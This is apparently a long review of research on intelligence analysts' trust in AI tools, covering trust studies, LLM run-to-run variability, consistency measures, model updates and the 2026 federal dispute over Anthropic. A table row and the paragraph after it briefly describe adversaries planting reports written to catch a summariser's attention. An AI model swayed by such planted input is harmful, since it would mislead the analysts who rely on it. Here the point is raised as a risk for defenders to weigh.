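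Dorton writes the usual account as *T* = *f*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₘ), where *T* is trust and each *v* is the level of a factor such as reliability. He adds terms for other people's interactions with the tool, making it *T* = *f*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₘ, *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ). He says this formula is probably a gross oversimplification, and because he does not specify *f*, it cannot be used to predict how much any interaction matters. He also concedes that poor training data may be an ordinary sign of poor performance, in which case there would be fewer added terms than 27 interactions suggest.

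Other research looks at the organisation around the analyst. The Next Wave (2019), an NSA technology journal, describes a project by Paul Jones, S. Lynch and Kathleen Vogel on a digital assistant that helps analysts search large amounts of data. *The impact of AI on intelligence analysis* (Vogel, Reid and colleagues, 2021), a later qualitative study, treats algorithmic transparency together with collaboration, accountability and management. These subjects overlap. An assistant can recommend an analyst's next step only if it records the earlier ones, and an analyst may trust its recommendations but worry about which managers can read the record.

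### Trust and performance in an experiment

The interviews do not show whether people who trust a tool more also do better work with it. *The Role of Trust and Automation in an Intelligence Analyst Decisional Guidance Paradigm* (Hoye, Caylor and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 458 participants, whom the abstract does not identify as analysts. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three schemes for annotating language, then gave everyone three simulated intelligence tasks with an automated aid to guide their decisions. Participants with higher trust performed better on all types of task, and the link did not differ significantly between the annotation schemes.

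The researchers randomised the schemes, not the level of trust, so they could not show that trust improved the results. Participants who trusted the aid may have done well because they followed its good advice, or participants who were doing well may have credited the aid with some of their success.

The link between trust and performance also depends on how accurate the tool is. In the earlier example of yes-or-no questions, accepting more answers at random helped because the tool was right 80 per cent of the time. If the tool were right only 40 per cent of the time, accepting more answers at random would lower the expected share of correct decisions, from 60 per cent when the person rejects everything to 40 per cent when the person accepts everything. If trust and performance rise together in a study, the main reason may therefore be that the tool was accurate.

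### What British analysts and officials look for

In Britain, much of the public research comes from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Its researchers Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Alexander Babuta consulted people in the field for *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (2022). According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, they found that much depends on the analyst's expertise and that how analysts handle a tool's output varies greatly with context. They criticised technical explanations for concentrating on mathematics, and recommended different explanations for data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies. They also wanted agencies to offer data science as a support service and analysts to help test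 prototypes. The recommendation on testing fits the ten incidents in which trust depended on users' involvement.

In *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong looked more closely at expertise. They interviewed seven defence intelligence analysts by video for about 30 to 45 minutes each, and left out one whose role was very different. Each analyst talked through a memorable task from start to finish. One researcher grouped their statements into themes, and the analysts checked the diagrams drawn from their own interviews.

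The six described how they learn what a tool's user would need to know, though they did not discuss their trust in a particular tool. They learn to recognise unusual events by reading reports over a long period. They learn from experience, and from colleagues who review their drafts, when they have done enough research. One stressed the need to record caveats and assumptions, so that an analyst can later defend a judgement or see how to challenge it. Software that reads the reports for analysts would take away some of the practice that teaches them to spot its mistakes. Two of Dorton's participants believed this had already happened to their colleagues.

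The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, commissioned another CETaS project, which focused on senior officials. For *AI and Strategic Decision Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, individually or in groups, between June 2023 and January 2024. They also ran an election-security exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed outputs from an imaginary classifier.

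Decision-makers wanted a high level of assurance about a system's performance and security. Without a robust assurance process, they generally had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than to determine their causes. They were also more willing to trust an AI finding when non-AI sources that people could interpret supported it. This caution seems sound, because officials can often check whether an event took place, but its cause may remain in dispute for years. However, the officials had nothing real at stake, and Hughes and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when they know someone is observing them.

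### Evidence on current tools

Most of this evidence comes from small groups of volunteers, and the incidents Dorton and Harper studied predate current conversational tools. A classifier gives every user the same kind of output, but a conversational tool's answer depends partly on how the user words the question, so two analysts can have quite different experiences of the same tool. Hughes and colleagues note that analysts have to learn how to phrase their questions.

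Laboratory tasks also leave out some of the conditions analysts work under. *Human centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis*, a British government guide, contrasts clean laboratory conditions with real use, where it is hard to know what is going on. Participants in a simulated task have no policymaker waiting for their answer, and researchers usually replace secret reporting with material they can publish.

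Recent academic work repeats the case for studying real use. *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that researchers often examine trust too narrowly and could learn from more naturalistic methods. Vogel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Analysis*, calls for agencies to consider human factors before they design, develop and deploy a tool. Neither reports new measurements of analysts at work. The Israeli and West Point experiments described earlier tested people in military service, but on targeting and aircraft identification. No public study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed working intelligence analysts over time as they used a conversational tool.

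### Four routes to trust

Together, the studies suggest that analysts come to trust a tool by using it, checking its output against sources, listening to colleagues and relying on an institution's approval.

Analysts learn about a tool's frequent and obvious errors by using it. The signals collector learned this way which of two jobs the tool could do. But finding no errors is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An analyst who has checked 30 of a tool's translations and found no error can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 10 per cent. This assumes that the 30 were a fair sample and that the tool has not changed since.

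An official interviewed by Hughes and colleagues suggested that a record of past uses could help analysts judge a model's accuracy. Such a record would be more informative if analysts pooled their checks. If ten analysts made 300 checks between them and found no errors, the upper limit on the model's estimated error rate would fall to about 1 per cent. However, the pooled checks would need to come from similar work.

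Experience with a tool comes from past cases, whereas checking its sources can show whether its current output is justified. Another interviewee told Hughes and colleagues that a language model must cite its sources accurately so that analysts can verify its claims. By opening the cited reports, an analyst can find an invented citation or a misread sentence, but not a report that the tool left out. Accurate sources also don't prove that an inference is sound. For example, three genuine reports of fuel convoys may be consistent with both an exercise and an invasion.

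Hughes and colleagues point out that checking also uses up the time that the tool saved. Suppose that reading sixty reports takes five hours, and that a summariser reduces them to 30 sentences that take ten minutes to read. If an analyst spends six minutes checking each sentence, checking them all takes three hours, and the saving shrinks from almost five hours to less than two. Analysts under pressure will check only some of the sentences, and how well that works depends on whether they can tell which ones are doubtful.

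Colleagues can warn a newcomer about failures that one person might take years to encounter. One naval participant trusted a tool a little before ever using it, because the participant trusted the team that was already using it. Such a recommendation is valuable if several people have tested the tool separately, but if five analysts all rely on the word of a sixth, their agreement adds nothing to that one person's experience. Analysts already know this problem from reporting that seems to come from several sources but traces back to one. With a conversational tool, a colleague's good results may also depend partly on how that colleague asks questions.

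A colleague's confirmation of an output raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a tool is right 70 per cent of the time about whether a threat is present, and a threat was as likely as not beforehand. If the tool reports a threat, the probability of one is 70 per cent. If a second team reaches the same answer by an independent, equally reliable method, the probability rises to 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 per cent. If the second team put the same data through the same tool, the probability stays at 70 per cent. The more agencies share a system, the more often apparent confirmation will come from running the same data through the same tool.

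Institutions can test a tool's security, robustness and performance on large sets of cases with known answers, which no single analyst can do. Hughes and colleagues recommend a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence, with minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and a record of known bias. Each organisation would be responsible for making sure that a system suits a specific problem, and the programme would accredit its process for doing so. Central approval does not guarantee that a system suits a particular task, since a summariser may meet every general requirement and still summarise intercepted conversations about troop movements poorly.

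Approval therefore helps an analyst only if it states which tests the tool passed and for what use. A security assessment, like the one that used to add at least nine months to CIA purchases, checks whether a tool is safe to install, not whether its summaries are accurate.

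## Predictability and repeatability

Analysts who pool their checks of a tool assume that it behaves the same way for all of them. That assumption is often wrong for language models. Two analysts can put the same question to the same version and get different answers, and so can one analyst who asks twice. The Intel at the Edge podcast episode *Is AI Actually Useful for Intelligence Analysis?*, which features two CIA veterans, has a segment on "The Repeatability Problem with LLMs". How much the problem matters depends on what the analyst needs from the tool, and people often confuse four different properties.

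### Four properties of a tool

Repeatability means that the same version of a tool, given the same input and settings, returns the same output within a stated tolerance. For example, an analyst gives a summariser the same sixty border reports twice in one afternoon, and both summaries say that three sources describe fuel convoys.

A result is reproducible if another person can reach it from the recorded inputs, software version and steps. For example, if an analyst uses an AI tool to summarize sixty reports, a colleague should be able to produce the same summary months later from the analyst's notes. The summary isn't reproducible if the analyst kept no list of the reports, even if the software is repeatable and always gives the same output for the same input.

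Predictability is how well a user can tell beforehand how a tool will behave on a case, including where it will err. For example, an analyst who has learned that a summariser counts an informant twice whenever two agencies report the same conversation can check the source count in those cases.

A tool is accurate if its output is correct. Suppose a summariser is run twice on the same three reports, two of which come from one informant, and it writes "three sources" both times. The summariser is repeatable and predictable but inaccurate. The analyst can still work with it, because a known error is easy to correct.

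Software can repeat many errors in this way. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports three runs of each model on 1,273 questions. A model called Luna Decisions chose the same answers in every run and scored 89.08 per cent, so it got the same questions wrong each time, roughly one in nine. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) deliberately measure consistency without regard to whether the repeated result is good. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes or five failures in five attempts score 1, while four successes and one failure score 0.36.

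Wording can also vary while the substance stays the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that a model asked 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 different texts. They first diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City, both of which are correct. A test that requires identical text would count this as a failure, so a tolerance has to specify what must stay the same. In the medical benchmark, a model called JEV chose the same answer in all three runs for 98 per cent of questions. The probability it gave that answer was identical across runs for only 45 per cent, although the average change between two runs was about 1.5 percentage points.

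### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Sampling is the most obvious source of variation. Suppose the model has produced "A resumption of missile tests is" and gives "likely" a probability of 60 per cent, "possible" 30 per cent and "unlikely" 10 per cent. The software usually picks the next word at random according to these probabilities, so four answers in ten will use a word other than "likely". A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most probable words. At zero, the software always picks the most probable one.

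On most services, output can vary even at temperature zero, the setting that should make it repeatable and the one used for all the Feynman texts. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme case: adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and it adds numbers in an order that depends on the batch's size. An analyst's question may therefore be processed with slightly different arithmetic in the morning than at midnight. The same batch would give the same result every time, but users can't control how many other people are using the server.

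Such tiny differences seldom change which token ranks highest. But when two candidates are almost tied, they can reverse the order, and every later token depends on the one chosen. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in batches. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens at the start. After the first mismatch, most of the answers they plotted had almost no further run of matching tokens.

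The model may also receive a different prompt even when the analyst types the same question. Besides the question, the prompt can contain standing instructions from the vendor or the agency, the date, earlier parts of the conversation and notes about the user. If an administrator adds a line asking for caution on military matters, later answers may be milder. The tool may still be repeatable by the definition above, since its input has changed, but the analyst can't see the change, so the tool will seem inconsistent.

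Retrieval has a similar effect. Many tools search a store of documents and put the best matches into the prompt. If a tool uses the ten best matches and three better ones arrive overnight, three of yesterday's documents drop out, perhaps including the only one that contradicted the rest. New reporting should change an answer, so this variation may be an improvement, but the analyst can judge that only if the tool lists the documents it used.

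Analysts phrase the same question differently. Rabanser and colleagues tested five paraphrases of each task and found that models differed substantially in how sensitive they were to the wording, even though most coped well with technical faults. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) compared 14 frontier models on data analysis and found that those most likely to reach correct conclusions under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change them when pushed towards a particular answer. An analyst who asks "What shows that this is only an exercise?" may therefore get support for a hypothesis they already favour. More reassuringly, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models' forecasts stayed well calibrated when the prompt varied. Both findings can hold because forecasts can stay calibrated on average while individual answers move in both directions.

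### Deterministic inference and its cost

Inference means running a trained model to get an answer, and it is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations in which batch size affected the order of addition so that it no longer did. All 1,000 Feynman texts then came out identical. On a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement.

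The developers of SGLang, open-source software for running language models, soon added the method to it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent in this deterministic mode. In one test of 50 trials, normal operation produced as many as 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced one. Users can also fix the seed, the number from which SGLang generates its random draws, to make sampled answers repeatable. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it is still much slower than normal operation.

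Work in 2026 has concentrated on how much determinism slows a server down. Gond and colleagues measured a server producing 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one request required deterministic output, all 11 slowed down and the total fell to about 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates text the fast way, replays it in fixed-size blocks and discards whatever doesn't match. More than half of requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need determinism skip the check. An agency could use such a system to accept the slowdown only when an answer will support a published judgement. *CoRun* (2026) reports that the original approach slows single matrix multiplications by up to 36.2 times, and proposes a more efficient way of scheduling requests. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the whole system has to be deterministic, not just the arithmetic, because the server's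 scheduler and cache decide what goes into each calculation.

None of this work addresses hidden prompts, changes to the document store or differences in phrasing. Thinking Machines Lab notes that results may differ on another processor or software version.

Determinism slows a tool down and also hides how probable the alternative answers were. In the missile example, a deterministic tool at temperature zero would output "likely" every time, although the model gave other words 40 per cent of the probability. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference and for preserving this variability. Analysts can have both variability and repeatability if they record 20 seeds and run the question once with each. They can then see the spread of answers, and a colleague with the same system can repeat all 20 runs exactly.

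### Twenty identical queries

Suppose an analyst asks a tool 20 times how likely a government is to resume missile tests, keeping the wording, tool version, documents and settings the same. The tool returns "likely" 13 times, "roughly even chance" 5 times and "unlikely" twice. Three common measures of consistency give very different figures for these 20 answers.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
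|---|---|---|
| Share of the commonest answer | 13 ÷ 20 | 65% |
| Chance that two runs agree | (78 + 10 + 1) ÷ 190 | 47% |
| Chance that three runs all agree | (286 + 10) ÷ 1,140 | 26% |

The second row shows how often pairs of runs agree. Twenty runs form 190 pairs, of which 78 match on "likely", 10 on "roughly even chance" and 1 on "unlikely", a total of 47 per cent. The third row does the same for groups of three. Published studies use different measures. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) defines consistency as the share of the most common answer, while *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the same set of judgements, pairs of runs agreed 84.2 per cent of the time and all three runs 76.3 per cent. Two vendors using different measures could therefore report 65 per cent and 47 per cent consistency for equally stable tools.

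The analyst may infer that one run would have been a poor guide to what the tool returns. The variation is also too wide to be explained by borderline wording alone. A tool whose estimate hovered around 55 per cent would switch between "roughly even chance" and "likely" on the standard American scale, but it would not return "unlikely", which means at most 45 per cent. With only 20 runs, the long-run share of "likely" could plausibly lie anywhere between about 43 and 82 per cent.

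The 65 per cent figure describes the software's answers and isn't direct evidence about the government, so the analyst may not infer that missile tests have a 65 per cent chance of resuming. That mistake is easy to make because 65 per cent falls within the range for "likely". Nor does the figure mean that "likely" has a 65 per cent chance of being the right word. The analyst also shouldn't treat the result as 13 analysts outvoting seven. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) points out that repeated scores come from one configured system and don't show agreement among independent raters.

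Getting the same answer 20 times would not show that it was right. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered wrongly, sampled 15 more answers to each, and counted how often all 15 repeated the original error. Larger models made fewer errors that varied from run to run, but about as many that never varied. A detection method that looks for disagreement between samples did about as well as guessing on these unvarying errors.

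Repeated runs are most useful for finding out why an answer changed. Suppose the analyst adds a new report and "likely" now comes up in 16 of 20 runs. The difference from the earlier 20 runs could easily be due to chance, so the analyst has no good grounds for attributing the change to the report. With only one run before and one after, the analyst would not know that chance was a possible explanation.

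### Measurements on forecasts and judgements

Published figures for current models range from near-perfect repeatability to frequent disagreement, partly because the tasks differ. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a language model made three forecasts from each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96 per cent of the variance lay between survey responses and 4 per cent between repeated calls. This split depends heavily on how much the cases vary. If a tool's answers to the same case have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, 96 per cent of the variance lies between cases when the standard deviation between cases is 20 points, but only 61 per cent when it is 5 points, even though the tool's run-to-run variation is the same.

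Models give less consistent answers when they have to reach a yes-or-no verdict on weak evidence. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) reports tests in which models repeatedly judged whether financial returns were predictable in identical simulated samples. Two runs reached different verdicts 12 per cent of the time for Opus, 15 per cent for Sol and 20 per cent for Terra, all frontier models. The smaller Qwen3-32B was much less consistent. All three of its runs agreed on only 15 per cent of the samples that contained a faint real effect.

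Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on web research and customer-service tasks, running each task five times. Most models often completed a task on one attempt and failed it on another. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers set temperature to zero where the provider allowed it, so the models may be even less consistent in ordinary use.

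Evidence on intelligence-like questions is older and comes from models that are now outdated, so the error rates may no longer hold. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that all five models studied gave recommendations that differed in substance from run to run. They were more consistent when asked to respond to a specific incident, which the researchers thought might be because there were fewer reasonable options. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), the interval for models' average scores was at most 0.02 wide when they extracted facts from reports, but it reached 0.06 when they had to generate information. Both studies found that models answer more consistently on narrower tasks, and this is more likely to still be true than the specific error rates.

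High raw agreement can also be misleading. In a test reported in *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a model twice scored 57 responses to medical cases for risk and gave 88 per cent of them the same score both times. Weighted kappa, which allows for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when nearly every case gets the same score. A tool that rated every judgement "moderate confidence" would be perfectly repeatable, but its ratings would give the analyst no useful information.

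Another way to test consistency is to ask related questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests, for example, whether the probabilities that an event will and won't happen add up to one. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) applies a similar test to systems whose separate components each estimate one of several mutually exclusive outcomes. The three estimates for which party would win New York's 2026 election for governor were 83, 26 and 24 per cent, a total of 133 per cent. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) calls such incoherence "the rule rather than the exception" when a model answers each question separately. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* is again more favourable, reporting that most models correctly understand mutually exclusive and nested outcomes. A model can understand how outcomes are related and still give inconsistent estimates when asked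 about each one separately. Analysts can run this check before the outcome is known, because estimates for mutually exclusive outcomes can't all be right if they add up to more than 100 per cent.

Turning numbers into words adds more variation. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, ten times each, what probability each of 11 expressions conveyed. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but on average they put "possible" at about 51 per cent, while people put it at about 37 per cent. Asking a model to explain its number made its answers more consistent but increased the differences between models. An agency that requires explanations may therefore get more repeatable answers from each tool but larger differences between tools.

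*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate, from a single run, how often a model would give the same answer again. A trained forecaster did better than two untrained readers, so one answer contains clues to its stability that are easy to miss. Rabanser and colleagues looked at a different clue, the agent's stated confidence. In recent models, it matched average success rates more closely than in earlier ones, but on the web research tasks it had become no better at separating successes from failures. An analyst would need that separation to choose which outputs to check.

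### Human analysts and repeatability

People aren't repeatable either, so demanding repeatability of software may seem unfair. In a 1964 essay, Sherman Kent, who long headed the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described a 1951 estimate that had called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Petridis and colleagues cite a review of 20 studies of the general public in which some people placed "possible" near zero and others near 50 per cent.

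People disagree about more than the meaning of words. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compares repeated analyses by AI agents with the work of 20 human research teams, and treats the teams' estimates as a distribution because they don't give a single answer. But social scientists aren't intelligence analysts, and Kent's story is about how a few people read one phrase. Neither shows how often two analysts with the same file would reach different judgements. Testing whether one analyst would reach the same judgement twice is even harder, because the analyst would remember the first. It is reasonable to believe that analysts are inconsistent, but there is no human rate to compare with the 12 to 20 per cent for frontier models.

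Defenders of human analysts can reply that a manager can question an analyst about the reasons for a judgement. This advantage is real but limited. People sometimes supply reasons after the fact, and a tool will also produce reasons if asked, but it is difficult to know whether those reasons led to the answer. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* that forecasting agents typically list evidence in prose and then attach a probability, with no calculation connecting the two. Their system starts from a base probability, converts it to odds and multiplies the odds by a number for each further piece of evidence. For example, a base of 20 per cent is odds of 0.25, and multipliers of 3 and 1.5 raise the odds to 1.125, or about 53 per cent.

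A reviewer can then ask why a report deserved a multiplier of 3, much as a manager would question an analyst. The method also made GPT-5.4's forecasts somewhat more accurate on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, lowering its Brier score, an average squared error, from 0.134 to 0.123. However, the model still produced the 3, and another run might produce a 2. This makes a tool harder to hold to last week's answer than an analyst, because it may generate a new one when asked again.

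The other reply is that analysts don't all make the same mistake, whereas a tool can repeat one error across a whole service. Suppose each of ten analysts has a 20 per cent chance of missing a sign of invasion. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on one tool that misses the sign in every run, they all miss it. Real analysts fall somewhere between these cases, because they read the same reporting and share assumptions. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons shows that many people can make the same mistake without any software. Analysts are therefore less independent than the reply implies, but a shared tool still removes whatever independence they had.

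Perfect repeatability can therefore also make a shared error harder to notice. If a tool misses the sign in a random fifth of its runs, and ten analysts query it separately, some will almost certainly see the sign, and comparing notes will expose the problem. If it misses the sign every time, their notes will match and comparing them won't reveal the error. A second model may help in that case. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B always repeated its error. Those were older models answering questions with known answers, and two models reading the same misleading report may well agree more often.

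## What happens to trust when the tool changes

An analyst who has spent months finding out where a summariser goes wrong has learned how one version of it handles one kind of material. If the version or the material changes, part of that knowledge stops being true, and the analyst usually can't tell which part.

### Kinds of change

Tools change in at least eight ways, and who can notice a change depends on its type. The examples below use the disputed border again.

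| Kind of change | Example | Who is placed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from use | A ranker moves up reports like those the analyst opened last week | Nobody in particular, since every click changes the tool a little |
| Scheduled retraining | The agency retrains its launcher detector each quarter on recent imagery | The team that retrains it |
| Silent vendor update | The vendor puts a new model behind the summariser and keeps the old name | The vendor, and sometimes the agency's administrators |
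| New instructions or memory | An administrator adds a line asking for caution, or the tool stores a note that the analyst likes short answers | The administrator, or an analyst who can open the stored notes |
| New documents in the store | Three overnight reports push older ones out of the ten that the tool reads | Whoever maintains the store |
| Drift | The army starts covering launchers with tarpaulins, which the detector never met in training | Nobody, until someone tests the tool on recent images |
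| Deception by an adversary | The army sets out inflatable launchers, or plants reports written to catch the summariser's attention | The adversary |
| Replacement of the whole model | The agency drops one company's model and installs another's | Usually everyone |

Drift and deception do not change the software. The version number stays the same, and the detector would get the same score if the agency repeated last year's acceptance test, because the test images still show launchers without tarpaulins. Deception is worse than drift because an adversary who has worked out what the detector misses will hide the launchers that matter most. The tool's average accuracy may then hardly fall while its value for warning disappears.

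A ranker that learns from clicks changes with use, so it has no version in the ordinary sense. If an analyst mostly opens reports about troop movements, the ranker moves similar reports up the list, the analyst opens those too, and reports that the army is short of fuel drop too far down to be noticed. Two analysts who started with identical rankers in January can have different ones by June, and neither would then learn much about their own ranker by pooling their checks.

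Whether an update is silent depends on where the tool runs. On an ordinary internet service, the vendor can change the model at any time, but a government network may not allow that. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), nobody disputes that the AI company Anthropic has no access to its Claude models once they are running in a national security system. If so, a new version arrives only when somebody delivers and installs it, which means someone fairly close to the analyst knows about the change, even if the analyst doesn't.

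The same order describes how one product name can cover different tools. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. National security users had a separate version, Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions on use. An analyst who moved from one agency to another could wrongly assume that "Claude" would behave the same way at both.

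### Replacing a model by order

The dispute that led the CIA to insist on several vendors also produced the best-documented case of an AI tool being replaced entirely. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. American intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, so some users stood to lose a tool they had used for well over a year.

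The courts have since split. The California court blocked the government-wide order in March, as A&O Shearman's *DoW And Anthropic Showdown Continues* (2026) reports, and on 27 August it held that the government's actions were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. It has granted a permanent injunction, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. But the Pentagon had also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under a separate procurement law. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one, which lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny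 Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The ban still stands at the Pentagon, which includes the NSA and the NGA.

Some agencies found the switch technically easy. About 100 Treasury engineers had been using Anthropic's products for coding, and a spokesman told FedScoop that they had moved to other companies' tools without trouble (*NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*). The State Department's chatbot, StateChat, already ran on several models, so officials could remove Claude and keep the chatbot. But NASA had two chatbots based on Claude and no obvious substitute.

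Programmers can check a new tool more easily than many other users, because they can run the code it writes and see within minutes whether it works. Thousands of State Department staff use StateChat to summarise, draft and translate, which is closer to what analysts do. After the switch, they would have seen the same interface, but the tool would have made different errors. In FedScoop's *Secret Service ditches Anthropic's Claude*, the Secret Service's chief information officer described the models as "easy to change out" but also said that people have to be able to test a tool and have confidence in its output. No agency appears to have published a comparison of what its tools produced before and after the switch.

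One argument for removing Claude was that its behaviour was unreliable. At a hearing in May, one of the Washington judges said that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in the California case, the government conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If so, replacing Claude with another model does little to improve predictability, and users lose the benefit of what they had learned about Claude.

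### When a better tool makes decisions worse

An update that makes a tool more accurate can still do more harm than good if users' knowledge of when to trust it no longer holds, as Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They imagine a doctor whose software predicts with 95 per cent accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she keeps trusting its predictions for them.

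Their experiment used a game, which they also describe in a shorter paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Paid online workers decided whether each of 150 objects was defective. An AI named Marvin suggested an answer, which was right 80 per cent of the time. A worker could accept it, or press a button that computed the right answer but earned the worker nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, so a worker who accepted every suggestion would break even on average. The only way to make money was to learn where Marvin failed, for example on objects that were both blue and square. The researchers generated the true answers at random, so nobody could get better at the task itself.

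After 75 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 per cent. Some workers got a compatible update, after which Marvin failed on only some of the objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, after which Marvin also failed on objects it used to get right. For a third group, Marvin kept its old pattern of failure but made fewer errors. Compared with workers whose Marvin never changed, those with the compatible update did better and those with the incompatible update did worse, even though that update also made Marvin more accurate. The scores of workers with the incompatible update settled again once they had relearned where Marvin failed.

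The stakes contributed to this result. A worker who knew all of Marvin's failures would average 3.2 cents an object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, so the update could add at most 0.2 cents an object. Each new error that a worker accepted cost 16 cents. If wrong answers had been cheaper, workers might have earned more with the more accurate Marvin despite its new errors. Workers relearned by seeing their result after every object. An analyst who waits a year for an outcome would take far longer to recover.

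Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

A score of 100 per cent means that the update introduces no new errors. New errors harm a user only where that user trusted the tool, but the score counts all of them because developers can't track what every user has learned.

To test how ordinary retraining affects compatibility, the researchers trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital. The first model in each pair was trained on 200 examples and the second on 5,000. The second always performed better overall, but compatibility ranged from 76 per cent down to 40 per cent. The lowest score came from one of the models predicting deaths, which got 60 per cent of the cases wrong that the old version had got right. Most updates involve a smaller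 increase in data, so routine retraining may do less damage.

Developers can reduce new errors by changing what training minimises. This is normally a loss *L*, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. Bansal and colleagues instead minimise *L* + *λD*, where *D* is the same loss counted only on examples that the old version got right. If *λ* is zero, training proceeds as usual, and a larger *λ* penalises the new version more for errors on those examples. They found that developers could often raise compatibility at first with little drop in accuracy, but that raising it further reduced accuracy more.

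Later work tried to tailor the penalty to each user. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) reports that personalized updates improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7 per cent on average in one set of tests. The gains ranged from about 4 per cent for some users to 60 per cent for another, and several versions of the method did worse than an update without tailoring. In an intelligence service, personalized updates would also prevent colleagues from comparing their experiences of the same tool.

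### Eighty new errors

An incompatible update can hurt users who relied on the tool in cases it used to get right. In a constructed example, version 1 of a tool is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and version 2 in 850, but both are right in only 720. Version 2 therefore gets 80 cases wrong that version 1 got right.

| | Version 2 right | Version 2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
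| Version 1 wrong | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises by five percentage points, and compatibility is 720 ÷ 800, or 90 per cent. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, compatibility would be 85 per cent, the same as version 2's accuracy. A score of 90 per cent therefore means that version 2 is only slightly more likely to be right on the cases version 1 got right than on cases overall.

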